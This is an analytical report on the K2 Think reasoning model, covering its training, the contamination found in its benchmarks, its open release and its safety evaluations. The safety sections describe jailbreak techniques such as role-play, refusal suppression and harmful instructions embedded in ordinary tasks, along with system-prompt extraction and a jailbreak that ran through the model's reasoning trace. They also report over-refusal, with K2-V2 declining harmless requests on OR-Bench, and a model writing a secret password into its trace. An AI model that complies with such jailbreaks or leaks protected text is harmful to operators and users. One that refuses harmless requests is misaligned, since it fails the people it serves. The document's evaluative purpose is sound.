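# The K2 Think Technical Report: Safety Tests, Open Release and the September 2025 Jailbreak

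## What K2 Think is and what its technical report contains

K2 Think is a language model for mathematics, code and science that a university institute in Abu Dhabi released on 9 September 2025. It has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with most of the systems its makers wanted to rival. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long step-by-step working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the technical report released with the model, claims mathematics scores close to those of much larger models and devotes about two pages to safety tests.

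Within days, the security firm Adversa AI reported a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop, and researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the benchmark results. Judging either criticism, or the developers' own safety scores, requires knowing exactly what each party tested, which is less clear for K2 Think than one might expect.

### The developers

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) built the model. The university was five years old at the time of the launch, and its president, Eric Xing, is the last author on the report. MBZUAI (2025) announced the release jointly with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose backers include Microsoft, according to Storyboard18's *MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a low-cost reasoning model* (2025). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sits on MBZUAI's board,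 and he and the board's chairman both belong to Abu Dhabi's advisory council on AI.

In their acknowledgments, Cheng and colleagues thank G42 for computing infrastructure and for "significant expertise in evaluation methodology and safety protocols", but they don't explain what the protocols were. Because G42 helped develop K2 Think, its involvement does not make the developers' safety tests independent.

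K2 Think is sometimes confused with Kimi K2, a separate model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. IFM's use of the name "K2" goes back to K2-65B, an open model that MBZUAI dates to 2024, but K2 Think isn't built on that model. Only K2 Think's 70-billion-parameter successor from January 2026, described in MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2*, starts from one of the institute's own base models.

### Training

IFM built K2 Think from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A base model has learned to continue text, and developers then train it further to answer questions. Cheng and colleagues write that the model's size, 32 billion parameters, let them run experiments quickly and suits both research and consumer computing. They add that Alibaba had not tuned the model for reasoning, so IFM could credit any improvement to its own methods.

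The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model to reproduce example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. IFM used an existing public dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which pairs prompts with answers and reasoning traces from another reasoning model, AM-Thinking-v1. The prompts cover mathematics, code, science, instruction following and general chat. Most of the improvement came early, and the model levelled off at around 79% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians.

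The second stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Here the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. IFM used the Guru dataset, with nearly 92,000 such problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and the reading of tables. The algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem with one another. In its standard form, if the model makes several attempts and attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, the algorithm computes

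$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and attempts with a negative one less so. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

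This stage added only about 5% to the fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024. Alibaba's base model gained nearly 40% when the same procedure was applied to it directly, but it started much lower and did not catch up. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning had left the model less able to explore other ways of reasoning. Much of K2 Think's behavior therefore probably comes from the borrowed traces used for fine-tuning.

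This recipe does not include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage many developers use and in which models often learn to refuse harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues present verifiable rewards as a way to avoid the complexity and cost of RLHF by "directly optimizing for correctness". The training rewarded correct answers, and they describe no separate stage of safety training. K2 Think still refuses many harmful requests in their tests. It most likely learned to do so from Alibaba's base model, the general-chat part of the borrowed dataset, or both, but that is a guess, since the report contains no experiment on where the refusals came from.

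A later document, IFM's *K2-Think*, does mention safety measures. It is the current model card, the page that accompanies the downloadable model, and its terms of use refer to "various techniques to reduce bias, harmful outputs, and other risks in the model" without naming any. An earlier copy of the card from 10 September, LLM360's *K2-Think* (2025), has no terms of use. LLM360 is the open-model project that first hosted the download. The statement in the current card may refer to real work that nobody wrote up, but it also resembles standard disclaimer language, and without a description of the techniques it adds little to the report.

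### From question to answer

K2 Think can answer questions by itself, but IFM's benchmark results come from a system in which a second model helps it before and after it reasons. Cheng and colleagues say only that an instruction-tuned language model does the planning and an independent one does the judging. IFM's published code, *K2-Think-Inference*, uses one outside model for both jobs, and whoever runs the code chooses that model. The set-up instructions give Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with seven times as many parameters as K2 Think, as an example.

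The code handles a question as follows:

1. The helper decides whether the question is a hard problem in mathematics, science or coding, or one that needs information from the internet. If so, it lists up to four things worth searching for. The code never runs the searches; it treats the list as a set of topics.
2. The helper turns the topics into a plan, under instructions not to hint at the answer.
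3. K2 Think receives the question with the plan attached and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. If the helper has classed the question as easy, K2 Think gets the question alone.
4. The code makes three such attempts, each with its own plan. The helper compares the first answer with the second, then the winner with the third, and the code returns whichever survives.

The helper normally makes the final choice from the answers alone, without the traces. If an attempt ended before reaching a marked answer, the helper gets the last 2,000 characters of that attempt's trace. It is instructed to pick the response that "best answers the question".

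That instruction makes sense for a mathematics problem, but less clearly for a harmful request, where the right response may be to decline. If K2 Think refuses a request nine times in ten and the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one complies is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. The helper may then select the compliant answer because it answers the question. It could also tend to select refusals, which would make the whole system safer than K2 Think alone. Cheng and colleagues measured how much planning and selection each add to mathematics scores, but published no such comparison for safety.

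The last part of the design is speed. IFM serves the model on hardware from Cerebras, an American company that makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other makers cut into many chips. A model generates tokens one at a time and must read its parameters from memory for each one, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The Cerebras processor keeps all the parameters in memory on the chip. IFM combines this with speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. Cheng and colleagues report a speed of about 2,000 tokens per second, at which a 32,000-token response takes 16 seconds, compared with the roughly 160 they give for an ordinary cloud service. They describe the Cerebras service as already running, but MBZUAI promised it "soon" in the launch statement.

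### Weights, pipeline and website

The name K2 Think refers to a set of model weights, a pipeline and a website. A safety finding about one may not apply to the others.

K2 Think has open weights, which means that IFM published its trained parameters for download and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through a company. Users can also alter the weights, for instance by further training that removes refusals, and they write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A person who follows the instructions on IFM's model card runs K2 Think by itself, without a planner or selection among answers.

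The pipeline consists of the weights, the helper model and the code that connects them. On AIME 2024, Cheng and colleagues report 86.26% for the trained model alone and 90.83% for the pipeline. The model card for the weights lists 90.83%, though the weights presumably do not reach that score without the helper. The pipeline code also supplies its own system prompt, which introduces K2-Think as a helpful assistant trained by MBZUAI and explains the format of the trace and answer. The prompt contains nothing about harmful requests.

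IFM operates the website, k2think.ai, and other developers could request access to the same system through a programming interface. Cheng and colleagues describe it as their full reasoning system, opened for public use. They wrote at launch that they were already working on weaknesses in the public version. IFM writes the website's system prompt, can change it at any time, and can add input and output filters. An attack that worked on the website one week may therefore fail there the next. These changes don't affect copies of the weights that people have downloaded, so a filter on the website can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded copy.

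### The report as a document

Most of the report is about reasoning performance. After an introduction, its second section covers training, the pipeline and the Cerebras service, the third covers evaluation, and the fourth covers related research. The fifth is a discussion that includes a short argument for opening a running system to the public as well as its weights. The safety tests are in a subsection of the evaluation titled "Red-teaming K2-Think". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, often with attacks invented for that system. The report instead used 100 test cases from each of 23 existing public datasets, and K2 Think scored 0.75 overall on a scale where 1 is safest.

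Cheng and colleagues first posted the report on the project's own site. They also posted it to the preprint server arXiv in September 2025 and have since revised it there. The launch copy compares the Cerebras hardware directly with NVIDIA's chips. It lists the time for a 32,000-token response on an NVIDIA H100 as just under three minutes, and Cerebras's memory bandwidth as over 3,000 times that of the newer B200. Version 3 on arXiv leaves all of this out and refers only to "a regular cloud provider". The model card changed in the same way. The copy from 10 September compares Cerebras with a "Typical H100/H200 GPU setup", while the current one gives the same figures for a "Typical Cloud Service setup". None of these documents includes a reason for the change.

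The arXiv text also gives question counts for the code and science benchmarks, which the launch copy lacks. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, has 880 problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, has 2,500. In the launch copy, Cheng and colleagues wrongly wrote that K2 Think far outperformed OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, and gave the OpenAI model a score of 42.20. Their table lists it at 73.22, well above K2 Think's 63.97, and the 42.20 belongs to a different model in the next row. The tables are more reliable where they disagree with the text.

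Version 3 of the technical report has the same 23 safety scores and averages as the launch copy, and the same sentences promising further work on the weak spots. It therefore contains no new measurement of the model's safety, and its scores do not reflect any changes IFM made to the website after the launch.

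## Why the developers released it openly, and what outsiders found

K2 Think's developers expected that downloadable weights would one day be of little use to most people, so they wanted to open a running system as well. Because they had trained the model on public datasets, researchers at ETH Zurich were able to search the training data for test questions, and they found many.

### The argument for a public service

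Cheng and colleagues give their reasons in the introduction and in a discussion passage headed "Beyond Open Source". They were curious about how best to engineer the systems that serve large models to users. They also worry that as IFM's open models grow, fewer institutions will have the hardware to run them, and that at some point "simply making the weights and training artifacts public is no longer useful". They call this antithetical to the institute's founding ethos. They therefore added a public service to the usual release of weights, code and data. In the introduction they describe it as a "living system" that outsiders can stress-test while IFM keeps improving it.

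The worry about scale is reasonable. In September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. According to the K2 Team's paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the weights of the largest model take up 758 GB. *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's card for a compressed copy of that model, recommends a server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors. Many university groups don't have that kind of hardware to spare. K2 Think is much smaller, so the argument was mostly about future models.

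Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the obvious alternative of having other companies host open models for people who can't run them. For research, this has an advantage over a developer's own website because several hosts can run the same fixed weights, so a tester doesn't depend on any one of them.

IFM's website lets more people use the model, but IFM can replace what runs there. In January 2026 MBZUAI gave k2think.ai as the address of K2 Think V2, the model's successor, so anyone who went back to repeat a test from September would probably have been testing the new model. For a service to be as useful to researchers as weights are, IFM would have to keep old versions running, or at least label them and publish a log of changes, and Cheng and colleagues don't mention doing either.

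Access to the programming interface was also narrower than the main text implies. In the discussion, Cheng and colleagues describe K2 Think as "broadly available via API", but in a footnote to the introduction they write that the interface is "available upon request". Anyone IFM turned down could still use the website, but running thousands of test prompts through a chat page is much harder.

### What people could inspect

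IFM published K2 Think's weights, the fine-tuning code and the pipeline code. Both training datasets were public too. Another team had made the fine-tuning data, but two core contributors to K2 Think, Zhoujun Cheng and Shibo Hao, are the first two names on the paper for Guru, the reinforcement learning dataset.

The release lacked two important parts. Alibaba has not published the text it used to train Qwen2.5, so nobody outside the company knows most of what K2 Think was trained on. Cheng and colleagues also don't name the outside model that planned and judged answers in their tests, so nobody else can rerun those tests exactly. MBZUAI overstated K2 Think's openness in its launch statement by calling it a "fully transparent framework". A fully open release includes the data, code and records that others need to reproduce a model, and IFM could offer those only for its own training work.

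### The ETH Zurich re-analysis

The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich runs MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions recent enough that the questions are unlikely to be in their training data. One of K2 Think's four mathematics tests, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), comes from MathArena. In September 2025 the lab published a critique arguing that IFM had overstated K2 Think's performance.

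Its most serious finding was contamination, which means that test questions were present in the training data. A contaminated model may do well on those questions because it has practised them. The lab used approximate string matching, which can detect copies that differ slightly in wording or notation. It found at least 87 of the 173 questions in Omni-MATH-HARD, a set of olympiad problems, in K2 Think's training data, or about half the test. The true number could be higher, since the search would miss a thoroughly reworded copy. The lab said the questions came in through DeepScaleR, an older public collection included in both of K2 Think's training datasets.

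On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, the overlap was about 22% of the sample. The fine-tuning dataset excluded problems newer than its cut-off date, but IFM's sample included older ones, going back to July 2024.

We can't tell from the overlap how many extra answers K2 Think got right because of it. Since the weights are open, anyone could compare the model's accuracy on the 87 matched questions with its accuracy on the other 86, though one group may be harder. Rival models may also have trained on the same questions. Omni-MATH has been public since 2024, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek publishes its training data, so outsiders can't run the same search on it. Openness put IFM at a disadvantage by exposing it to a criticism that its competitors could not face in the same form, but that doesn't make the contaminated scores any more reliable.

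It is also unclear whether the base model had seen test problems during training. The Decoder reported on a study in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller relative of K2 Think's base model, the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 test. The model reproduced the missing text 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the problems. The study used a different Qwen model and a different test, so it can't settle what the 32B base model had seen, but it is a good reason not to assume that the base model hadn't seen test problems.

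The ETH lab also objected to the comparisons with other models. K2 Think's main results come from the pipeline, which picks the best of three attempts, while the other models gave single answers. The lab added that IFM had run OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort, although a higher setting was available, and had used outdated versions of some Qwen3 models. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge using an older version in one case, testing the original DeepSeek R1 instead of its May 2025 update. They say the update performs much like DeepSeek V3.1, which is in their table.

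Finally, the lab ran K2 Think on MathArena and judged it competent but well behind GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and behind even the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. In IFM's own table, however, GPT-OSS 20B scores more than 15 points below K2 Think in mathematics. Much of that disagreement probably comes from the effort setting and the pipeline. The ETH comparison is more useful for choosing between models because it treats them more alike.

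### How much the averages depend on one test

Even without the ETH lab's evidence, IFM's own tables are enough to show how fragile the headline result is. K2 Think's claim to match much larger models in mathematics relies on an average over four tests, weighted by the number of questions in each:

$$\text{weighted average} = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ and $n_i$ its number of questions. The two AIME papers and HMMT have 30 questions each and Omni-MATH-HARD has 173, so Omni-MATH-HARD makes up about 66% of the average. For K2 Think the calculation is

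$$\frac{30 \times (90.83 + 81.24 + 73.75) + 173 \times 60.73}{263} = 67.99$$

The table gives the scores that Cheng and colleagues report, with two kinds of average. They do not publish the equally weighted averages or the weighted average for K2 Think alone, but both can be calculated from their figures.

| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | Weighted by questions | Tests weighted equally |
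|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full pipeline | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 67.99 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think, model alone | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.58 | 84.59 | 81.88 | 57.76 | 67.20 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.87 | 82.49 | 83.54 | 53.22 | 64.43 | 77.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 87.09 | 82.71 | 67.29 | 58.88 | 65.78 | 74.0 |

With equal weight for each test, K2 Think drops from first to third among these systems, behind GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Neither method is wrong in itself. Weighting by questions counts every question equally, so small tests, whose scores are noisier, have less influence. But here it gives two thirds of the weight to a test that was partly in K2 Think's training data.

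K2 Think's weighted lead over GPT-OSS 120B is 0.79 points, or about two questions out of 263. It got about five more questions right on Omni-MATH-HARD and about three fewer on the other tests. If K2 Think got more than two of the 87 matched questions right only because it had trained on them, and GPT-OSS 120B had no such help, the lead disappears. It would take nine or ten such answers to erase K2 Think's lead over DeepSeek V3.1.

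Omni-MATH has other problems. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in datasets and evaluation methods keep undermining benchmarks, and they present a hand-revised version of Omni-MATH. A lead of two questions could easily depend on such errors.

The score for the model alone is the most important test of the claim that K2 Think does more with fewer parameters. Cheng and colleagues plot the full pipeline's score against a size of 32 billion parameters, which doesn't count the helper model. By itself, K2 Think's main model averages 63.6, and planning and selection add more than four points. Without them, it scores below GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a model of the same size that NVIDIA built from a related Qwen2.5 model and released two months earlier. It is fair to score the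 whole pipeline, since users care about the answer and not how many models produced it, and IFM does call K2 Think a system. But the same pipeline could be put around any of the rivals, and Cheng and colleagues don't report trying that.

K2 Think was stronger in mathematics than in coding and science. The pipeline scored 63.97 on LiveCodeBench, about ten points below GPT-OSS 120B, despite the benchmark's overlap with its training data. It also trailed GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 71.08 to 77.04, and on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.95 to 18.58. It was slightly ahead on the sub-problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, by 39.2 to 38.8. Overall, its scores are those of a good 32-billion-parameter model for mathematics, but they don't establish that it equals the larger models.

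### K2 Think V2 and the developers' response

The arXiv version of the report has no passage on contamination. IFM came closest to responding in January 2026, when it released K2 Think V2. MBZUAI wrote that the team had expanded Guru, filtered it by difficulty and "fully decontaminated" the training questions "from downstream evaluations". MBZUAI did not mention the ETH critique or explain how the team had searched for overlaps. But IFM uploaded the new version of Guru, so outsiders can check the claim the way the ETH lab checked the first model.

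V2 also came with results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. According to MBZUAI, V2 scored four points higher on the company's combined index than K2-V2, the IFM model it was trained from. On a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%, and the score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. An outside evaluation like this is better evidence than a developer's own table, but it doesn't validate the September 2025 scores, because V2 has a different base model and more than twice as many parameters.

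V2 was clearly more open than the first version because it replaced Qwen with an IFM base model, so people could also examine the pre-training data. MBZUAI called it the institute's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model, open from pre-training through post-training and built only with data that IFM had curated. The claim was limited to reasoning models, since MBZUAI had already described the 2024 model K2-65B as fully reproducible. Artificial Analysis ranked V2 joint first on its Openness Index with K2-V2 and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

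The term "sovereign" needs some qualification, because K2-V2 learned a good deal from GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose training data are secret. The K2 Team writes in *K2-Horizon* that GPT-OSS generated most of the answers in V2's fine-tuning data. Readers can inspect those answers, but they can't trace where GPT-OSS learned to give them.

### K2 Horizon and the missing data

IFM made its largest promise of openness with K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release included training data and would be a reference point for "what a truly open model release can look like" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

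Not all the data were available yet. Cornelißen (2026) tried the links the next day and reported in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that the servers denied access to both the pre-training and mid-training datasets. Neither was in IFM's list of public datasets. IFM's own pages were inconsistent about what was available. In *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, the card for one of the smaller models, IFM wrote that the training data and code "are public", but for the flagship it wrote that they "will be released". Cornelißen thought IFM had announced the release too early, not that it had committed fraud.

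IFM has since released much of the missing material. By November it had published 21.6 TB of pre-training data in five collections, along with 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the models at different points in training), according to *K2-Horizon*. It still does not redistribute the multilingual text, which makes up roughly 7% of the pre-training mixture, or the datasets it took from other publishers, which total about 9.4 trillion tokens of prepared text. At least some of those datasets, including NVIDIA's, are available from the original source.

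The more important gap is in mid-training and post-training, where IFM released the programs that generated the data but not the data themselves. Running those programs again should produce similar but not identical data, since language models write much of it. The K2 Team does describe its search for contamination in far more detail than IFM gave for either K2 Think model. It looked for runs of eight matching tokens between the training data and 208 benchmarks, scored the overlaps, and removed documents above a threshold for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. The highest rate was 0.026% of documents, or roughly 10,000 in a collection of about 40 million. The team acknowledges that its method misses paraphrased and translated questions.

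Outsiders can repeat that search on the published pre-training data, but they can't fully repeat it on the post-training data, the kind of data in which the ETH lab found K2 Think's test questions. In that one respect, K2 Think was easier to check than the much more open release that followed it, even though K2 Think used another developer's base model and an unnamed helper.

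## The developers' own safety tests

K2 Think did less well in IFM's safety tests than in its mathematics tests, and Cheng and colleagues published the safety results for each dataset. The model refused nearly every openly harmful question. It did much worse when the harm was harder to spot, and it usually revealed its own instructions when a user tried to extract them.

### The tests and the scores

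Cheng and colleagues gave K2 Think a safe score from 0 to 1 on each of the 23 public datasets, based on the 100 cases they drew from it. They don't define the score beyond noting that higher is safer. It is most likely the share of safe responses, so 0.35 would mean 35 safe responses out of 100. They sorted the datasets into four categories, averaged the scores within each, and then averaged the four results to get an overall score called Safety-4.

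| Category | Average | Scores of the individual datasets | Weight of each dataset in Safety-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of high-risk content | 0.83 | PhysicalSafety 0.49, HarmBench 0.56, Do-Not-Answer 0.88, SimpleSafetyTests 0.95, CoNA 0.97, ToxiGen 0.97, HarmfulQ 0.99 | 1/28 |
| Conversational robustness | 0.89 | DICES350 0.73, HH-RLHF 0.95, DialogueSafety 0.99 | 1/12 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | PromptExtractionRobustness 0.35, CyberattackAssistance 0.47, PersonalInfoLeak 0.86 | 1/12 |
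| Jailbreak resistance | 0.72 | LatentJailbreak 0.37, Do-Anything-Now 0.43, Persona Modulation 0.59, Refusal Suppression 0.76, One-Sided Statement 0.77, PromptInjection 0.77, Multilingual 0.83, Tense Change 0.84, Gandalf Ignore 0.87, Few-Shot Attack 0.96 | 1/40 |
| **Safety-4** | **0.75** | | |

HarmfulQ, the easiest of these for K2 Think, consists of bluntly harmful questions. HarmBench contains more specific requests on subjects including cybercrime, harassment, weapons and copyright. PhysicalSafety involves everyday actions that could hurt someone, described without alarming words, so the model has to infer the danger. CyberattackAssistance contains requests for help with hacking techniques, many phrased like ordinary technical work.

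The ten jailbreak datasets use different kinds of disguise or pressure, such as role-play, rewording, translation into other languages and instructions not to refuse. LatentJailbreak, on which K2 Think did worst, places a harmful instruction inside the text of an ordinary task such as translation. PromptExtractionRobustness instead tests whether the model keeps its system prompt secret, using prompts from an online game in which players tried to make a model reveal protected text.

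Cheng and colleagues write that K2 Think resists jailbreaks well when the attack is "immediately apparent" and less well when it is indirect. This matches most of the results, including the gap between HarmfulQ and PhysicalSafety, which isn't a jailbreak test. But it doesn't explain the result for Do-Anything-Now, a well-known, obvious role-play attack that got past the model more than half the time.

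The prompt-extraction score matters more for some operators of the model than for others. The system prompt in IFM's published pipeline is already public, so a user who extracts it learns nothing new. But a company that put confidential rules or a password into its own system prompt would risk exposing them to users.

### Comparison with other models

Cheng and colleagues compare K2 Think with eleven other models on reasoning, but they give no safety scores for any other model. Without a comparison, it's hard to know whether 0.35 is a bad result or a normal one on a hard test.

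Many of the dataset names match tasks in libra-eval, a software framework for safety testing introduced in *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), so a rough comparison with other models is possible. The conference version of that paper (Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for 25 older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several small open ones.

| Dataset | K2 Think | Average of 25 older models | Qwen-turbo |
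|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQ | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| PhysicalSafety | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| CyberattackAssistance | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LatentJailbreak | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| PromptExtractionRobustness | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

K2 Think scored lowest on prompt extraction, but other models also did poorly on it. The task had the lowest average of all 57 in the leaderboard, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the top model overall, scored only 0.25. K2 Think's results on HarmBench, PhysicalSafety and CyberattackAssistance are more worrying, because the older models handled those tasks much better on average.

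Qwen-turbo, an Alibaba chat model from the same Qwen2.5 generation as K2 Think's base model, did considerably better on the same three datasets. This may be because Alibaba's chat training taught refusals that IFM's reasoning training did not.

The comparison is approximate. The two sets of tests may have used different judges and samples, and most of the older models' scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests only about 20 cases per task. Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as those on HarmBench, PhysicalSafety and CyberattackAssistance, though a stricter judge could account for part of them.

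### The overall figure

With 100 cases per dataset, each score is fairly imprecise. If 35 of 100 responses were safe, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.26 \text{ to } 0.44$$

The test therefore can't show that K2 Think is worse at protecting its system prompt than at resisting LatentJailbreak, where it scored 0.37, but it clearly shows that the model is much worse at both than at preventing leaks of personal information, where it scored 0.86.

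Safety-4 combines 2,300 cases, so its sampling error is only about 0.02 either way. The bigger difficulty is interpreting an average of such different things. A model with perfect scores in three categories and no resistance to jailbreaks would also get 0.75.

The weights are a side effect of how many datasets each category contains. A dataset counts for 1/12 of Safety-4 if it is one of three in its category, but only 1/40 if it is one of ten. Raising the prompt-extraction score from 0.35 to 1 would lift Safety-4 from 0.75 to about 0.80, while a perfect score on LatentJailbreak would add less than 0.02. The weighting makes little difference to K2 Think's total, since a plain average of all 23 scores is also 0.75.

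Li and colleagues had already objected to simple averages when they combined safety with capability, because a model can make up for a weakness in one with strength in the other. They measured the distance from a perfect result instead. Applied to K2 Think's four categories, their approach gives

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.17^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.44^2 + 0.28^2}{4}} \approx 0.72$$

That is a little lower than 0.75, but a single number is a poor measure of safety against attackers who can choose their method. They will look for the one that works best, so the scores of 0.37 and 0.43 matter more than the jailbreak average of 0.72.

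Cheng and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.75 indicates "a solid baseline of safety". But a few lines earlier, they write that the jailbreak results show "a need to thoroughly improve our publicly deployed reasoning system". They also admit that K2 Think is prone to revealing its system prompt and helping with cyberattacks. These admissions describe the results better than the conclusion does, because "solid" is fair for direct requests but not for a category average of 0.56.

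### What the developers left out

Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the scores come from tests of the downloadable model, the full pipeline or the website.

Cheng and colleagues also don't explain how they judged the responses. If they used libra-eval, as the dataset names suggest, the method varied from test to test. Li and colleagues list string matching for prompt extraction, a specially trained classifier for HarmBench, and a language model as judge for most of the rest. They also list DialogueSafety as a single-turn test, although Cheng and colleagues present the score of 0.99 on it as evidence of robustness over several turns.

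Cheng and colleagues don't say how they would score a response in which the model writes out harmful details in its reasoning trace and then refuses. The score could depend on whether the judge read the trace or only the final answer. This omission is significant because Adversa AI's jailbreak used the trace.

None of the 23 datasets, as described, measures over-refusal (declining harmless requests), so a useless model that refused everything would do very well on most of these tests. Cheng and colleagues name "refusal calibration" as an area for improvement but publish no figure for it.

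The report has no dedicated test for help with biological weapons or other catastrophic misuse. HarmBench includes some requests about chemical and biological weapons, but Cheng and colleagues don't report those results separately. Refusal scores also wouldn't show how much the model could help once someone had removed its refusals, which matters for a model with open weights.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues don't say what safety score would have delayed K2 Think's release, though they call safe operation "essential" for an open release.

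The people who ran the tests weren't independent of the people who designed them. Haonan Li, a core contributor to K2 Think, and Xudong Han, another of its authors, co-wrote the red-teaming survey that the report cites for its benchmarks. They are also the lead authors of *Libra-Leaderboard*, and both work with LibrAI, the company behind libra-eval. MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025) describes LibrAI as a start-up founded in 2023 with support from the university's incubation centre. Their involvement gave IFM expertise in safety testing. The low scores make an attempt to flatter the model seem unlikely, but nobody outside the project checked them.

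### K2-V2 and K2 Think V2

IFM tested K2 Think again in December 2025, when it released K2-V2, the model behind K2 Think V2. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the new model scored higher than K2 Think in every category across 58 safety datasets under the same libra-eval protocol. K2-V2's training included data meant to teach it to resist jailbreaks.

K2-V2's results also show why over-refusal needs its own test. The model gave the desired response in 86.41% of cases across 72 datasets, but scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. Some of K2-V2's advantage over K2 Think may therefore have come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

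The K2 Team added that it had not trained K2-V2 to resist prompt extraction, because it does not conceal the system prompts of an open model. It also examined reasoning traces separately from answers. In a test where K2-V2 had to keep a password secret, it sometimes wrote the password in its trace while checking whether the user had guessed it.

K2 Think V2 followed in January 2026. MBZUAI published results from libra-eval in four areas:

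| Area | Safety rate | Risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | 98.20% | Low |
| Truthfulness and reliability | 97.98% | Low |
| Societal alignment | 97.25% | Low |
| Data and infrastructure | 83.00% | Critical |

On the model card, MBZUAI calls these results "Safety-4", the same name as before. The four areas average about 94%, but this is not comparable with K2 Think's 0.75 because the categories have changed. Jailbreak resistance is no longer one of them, and neither the announcement nor the card includes a score for jailbreaks or prompt extraction. The announcement links to a fuller report.

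The "Critical" label covers privacy, personal information and physical safety. MBZUAI doesn't give the threshold for the label, which evidently didn't stop it from releasing the model. The label is much harsher than Cheng and colleagues' description of the same number in September, when they counted K2 Think's 0.83 for refusing high-risk content as a strength.

MBZUAI also reports that V2 refused 89.5% of requests to generate exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, and calls this an improvement of "over 66%" on previous releases. That implies an earlier refusal rate of about 54% if the improvement is relative, or about 23% if it is in percentage points. Neither matches the obvious earlier figure, K2 Think's 0.47 on CyberattackAssistance, so MBZUAI was probably using a different test or a different earlier model.

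The claim about over-refusal is even harder to check, because MBZUAI says V2 "resolved" the problem but gives no score. V2 started from K2-V2, which had done badly on OR-Bench a month earlier, and the additional training that MBZUAI describes was mainly in mathematics, code and science. That training might have reduced unnecessary refusals as a side effect, but this would be surprising enough that MBZUAI should have reported a score.

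### K2 Horizon

*K2-Horizon* contains IFM's most thorough safety evaluation and fills several gaps in the K2 Think report. The K2 Team ran 88 chat tasks with up to 200 cases each, named the judge (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra), and specified that the judge graded only final answers. The team also tested K2-V2 and two models from other developers, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in the same way.

The largest K2 Horizon model and K2-V2 both averaged 0.901. K2-V2 scored higher on resisting jailbreaks (0.967 to 0.918) and on cybersecurity and privacy (0.911 to 0.828), while K2 Horizon scored much higher on answering harmless requests (0.800 to 0.637). The K2 Team warns against using a single number to call either model safer.

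Some of K2 Think's weak spots remain in K2 Horizon. K2 Horizon scored 0.760 on CyberattackAssistance, which looks like a large improvement on K2 Think's 0.47. On Gandalf, in which users try to extract a protected password, it scored 0.735, below K2 Think's 0.87. The judge and the samples may have changed between the two evaluations, so neither difference is strong evidence of a change in safety.

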